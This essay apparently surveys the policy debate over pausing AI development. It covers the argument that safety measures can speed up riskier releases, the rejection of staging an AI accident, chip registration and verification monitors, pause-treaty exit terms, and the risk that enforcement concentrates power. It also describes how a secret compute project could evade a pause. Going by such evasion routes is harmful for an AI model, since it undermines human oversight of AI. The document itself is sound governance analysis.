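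Suppose that without a certain safety measure, AI will fail early, and there is a 30% chance that the shock makes people stop for good. Otherwise they continue to a final catastrophe. With the measure, there is no early failure, and people avoid the final catastrophe only if the measure also works on the most powerful systems. The measure therefore lowers the risk of final catastrophe if it has more than a 30% chance of working on those systems. It also saves the victims of the early failure. The argument against safety work therefore holds only if the public would respond effectively to a modest disaster and safety methods rarely carry over to the most powerful systems.

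Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse. This assumes that nobody learns between climbs. They admit they have no decisive answer to an optimist who thinks a worse first fall would end all climbing, though they find the idea naive. They also accept that some measures, such as handles the climber can grab as she falls, reduce harm even if they let her go higher. Security against theft and the ability to shut down an AI system could work the same way.

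The argument is still a useful warning about safety work that mainly helps companies sell more powerful systems. AI that seems safe attracts investment, which speeds up development. A developer that counts a new safeguard as a reduction in risk should also count the added risk from the stronger system that the safeguard allows it to release.

None of this justifies allowing an accident or staging one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that their advice to use accidents for political purposes applies after an accident has happened. They say it does not support causing an accident, or standing by when one could have prevented it and had a duty to help. A staged failure would harm people for a political gain they never agreed to seek.

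Staging an accident would also be a bad plan in practice. Nobody can reliably control the size of an AI failure, and the July 2026 break-in did not quickly lead to a federal limit. If the public found out, people would have a reason to dismiss the next real accident.

### Building the brakes before they are needed

People who favor moving forward in steps usually respond to these worries by proposing that the means of stopping be built now, in case they are needed later. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes". He argues that if people admit there are realistic cases in which humanity survives only by slowing down, but oppose any serious slowdown, they are in effect planning to die in those cases. Building the ability to stop does not commit anyone to using it, so even people who doubt the danger can support building it. Barnett adds that governments would need much the same equipment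 and inspectors to slow or steer AI as to stop it.

The most urgent need is verification. Barnett recommends that governments find existing stockpiles of AI chips, require new chips to report their location, and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips. Barnett also recommends that they keep chip manufacturing concentrated and pay for monitors that can tell training apart from ordinary use. Those monitors are still prototypes and would have to withstand attacks by states. Without them, inspectors might have to watch a rival switch its chips off, which would also stop the chips' useful work.

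The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust, which is somewhat encouraging. But secret research is harder to find than a missile or a data center. Carlsmith notes that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons program for years while it was a party to the treaty banning such weapons. He calculates that, at recent rates of progress in algorithms, a secret project with 1% of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in about four and a half years. He thinks controls on computing power could make a pause reasonably reliable for a few years, but is much less confident about decades.

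Governments also need legal powers. Carlsmith favors safety checks before each new stage and would make them legally binding, with a neutral regulator to certify that companies had passed. The regulator would need to know what companies were building to act in time. Barnett proposes mandatory reports on capabilities and incidents, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps inspectors based permanently inside the companies, as at American nuclear plants.

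An alarmed government might have to act within weeks, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took about five years to negotiate and bring into force. The first limits on AI development would therefore depend on satellites, intelligence services and inspections that officials already trust. Better monitoring could replace these methods during a longer pause, provided governments had kept AI chips easy to find.

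### Agreeing on when to resume

A pause is easier to accept if the countries joining it know how it can end. Finke looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defense and the environment. None specified the conditions under which the whole agreement would become unnecessary. They mostly covered how long the agreement lasted and how a country could leave.

He judges possible conditions by whether they track the danger, whether countries can check them, how much freedom they leave to governments, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully. A fixed end date is easy to check but has little to do with safety, and it lets companies prepare for a new race when that date arrives. A condition based on progress in safety research tracks the danger more closely, but experts do not yet agree on how much progress would be enough.

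Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the countries could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He bases the notice period on how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a large data center. The fastest one so far took about four months.

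This is a workable compromise between permanent limits and none. Its weakness is that if extending the agreement past the fifth year requires everyone's consent, one impatient country could end it while AI was still dangerous. Finke suggests letting a smaller group of countries approve the next phase. A stronger rule would keep the existing limit in place until that group agreed on a replacement, though some governments might then refuse to join.

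### Who would control the brakes?

Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that it could give someone too much power. He worries less about domestic regulators because they need not own what they regulate, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. Rival countries have no shared regulator, so they might merge AI development into one international project, or one country might enforce the rules through military superiority. Whoever controlled the project or the superior forces could misuse that power, and the surveillance needed to find every secret research program would be dangerous in itself.

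Restraint could also help authoritarian governments. Democratic countries might slow down under their own laws while others continued, or lose their lead by sharing technical secrets with inspectors. Carlsmith thinks advocates of AI safety have sometimes been too reluctant to admit this. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would itself be an existential catastrophe, so decisions about restraint should take that risk into account too.

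Suppose, for illustration, there is a 20% chance that evidence will lead governments to impose limits, which would halve a 30% risk if they worked. If preparation raises the chance that the limits work from 30% to 80%, it lowers the total risk by 1.5 percentage points. On these grounds, preparation is worthwhile only if it adds less than that to the risk of permanent tyranny. Registering chips and requiring companies to report what their models can do would probably meet this condition, but a single worldwide AI project backed by overwhelming military force might well not.

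Unrestrained development, too, can concentrate power in a company or government that gets far ahead of everyone else. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, making their work public, and giving their powers an expiry date. An expiry date has the drawback Finke identified, but governments could reduce that drawback by letting the most intrusive powers, such as surveillance of researchers, expire first while keeping the register of chips.
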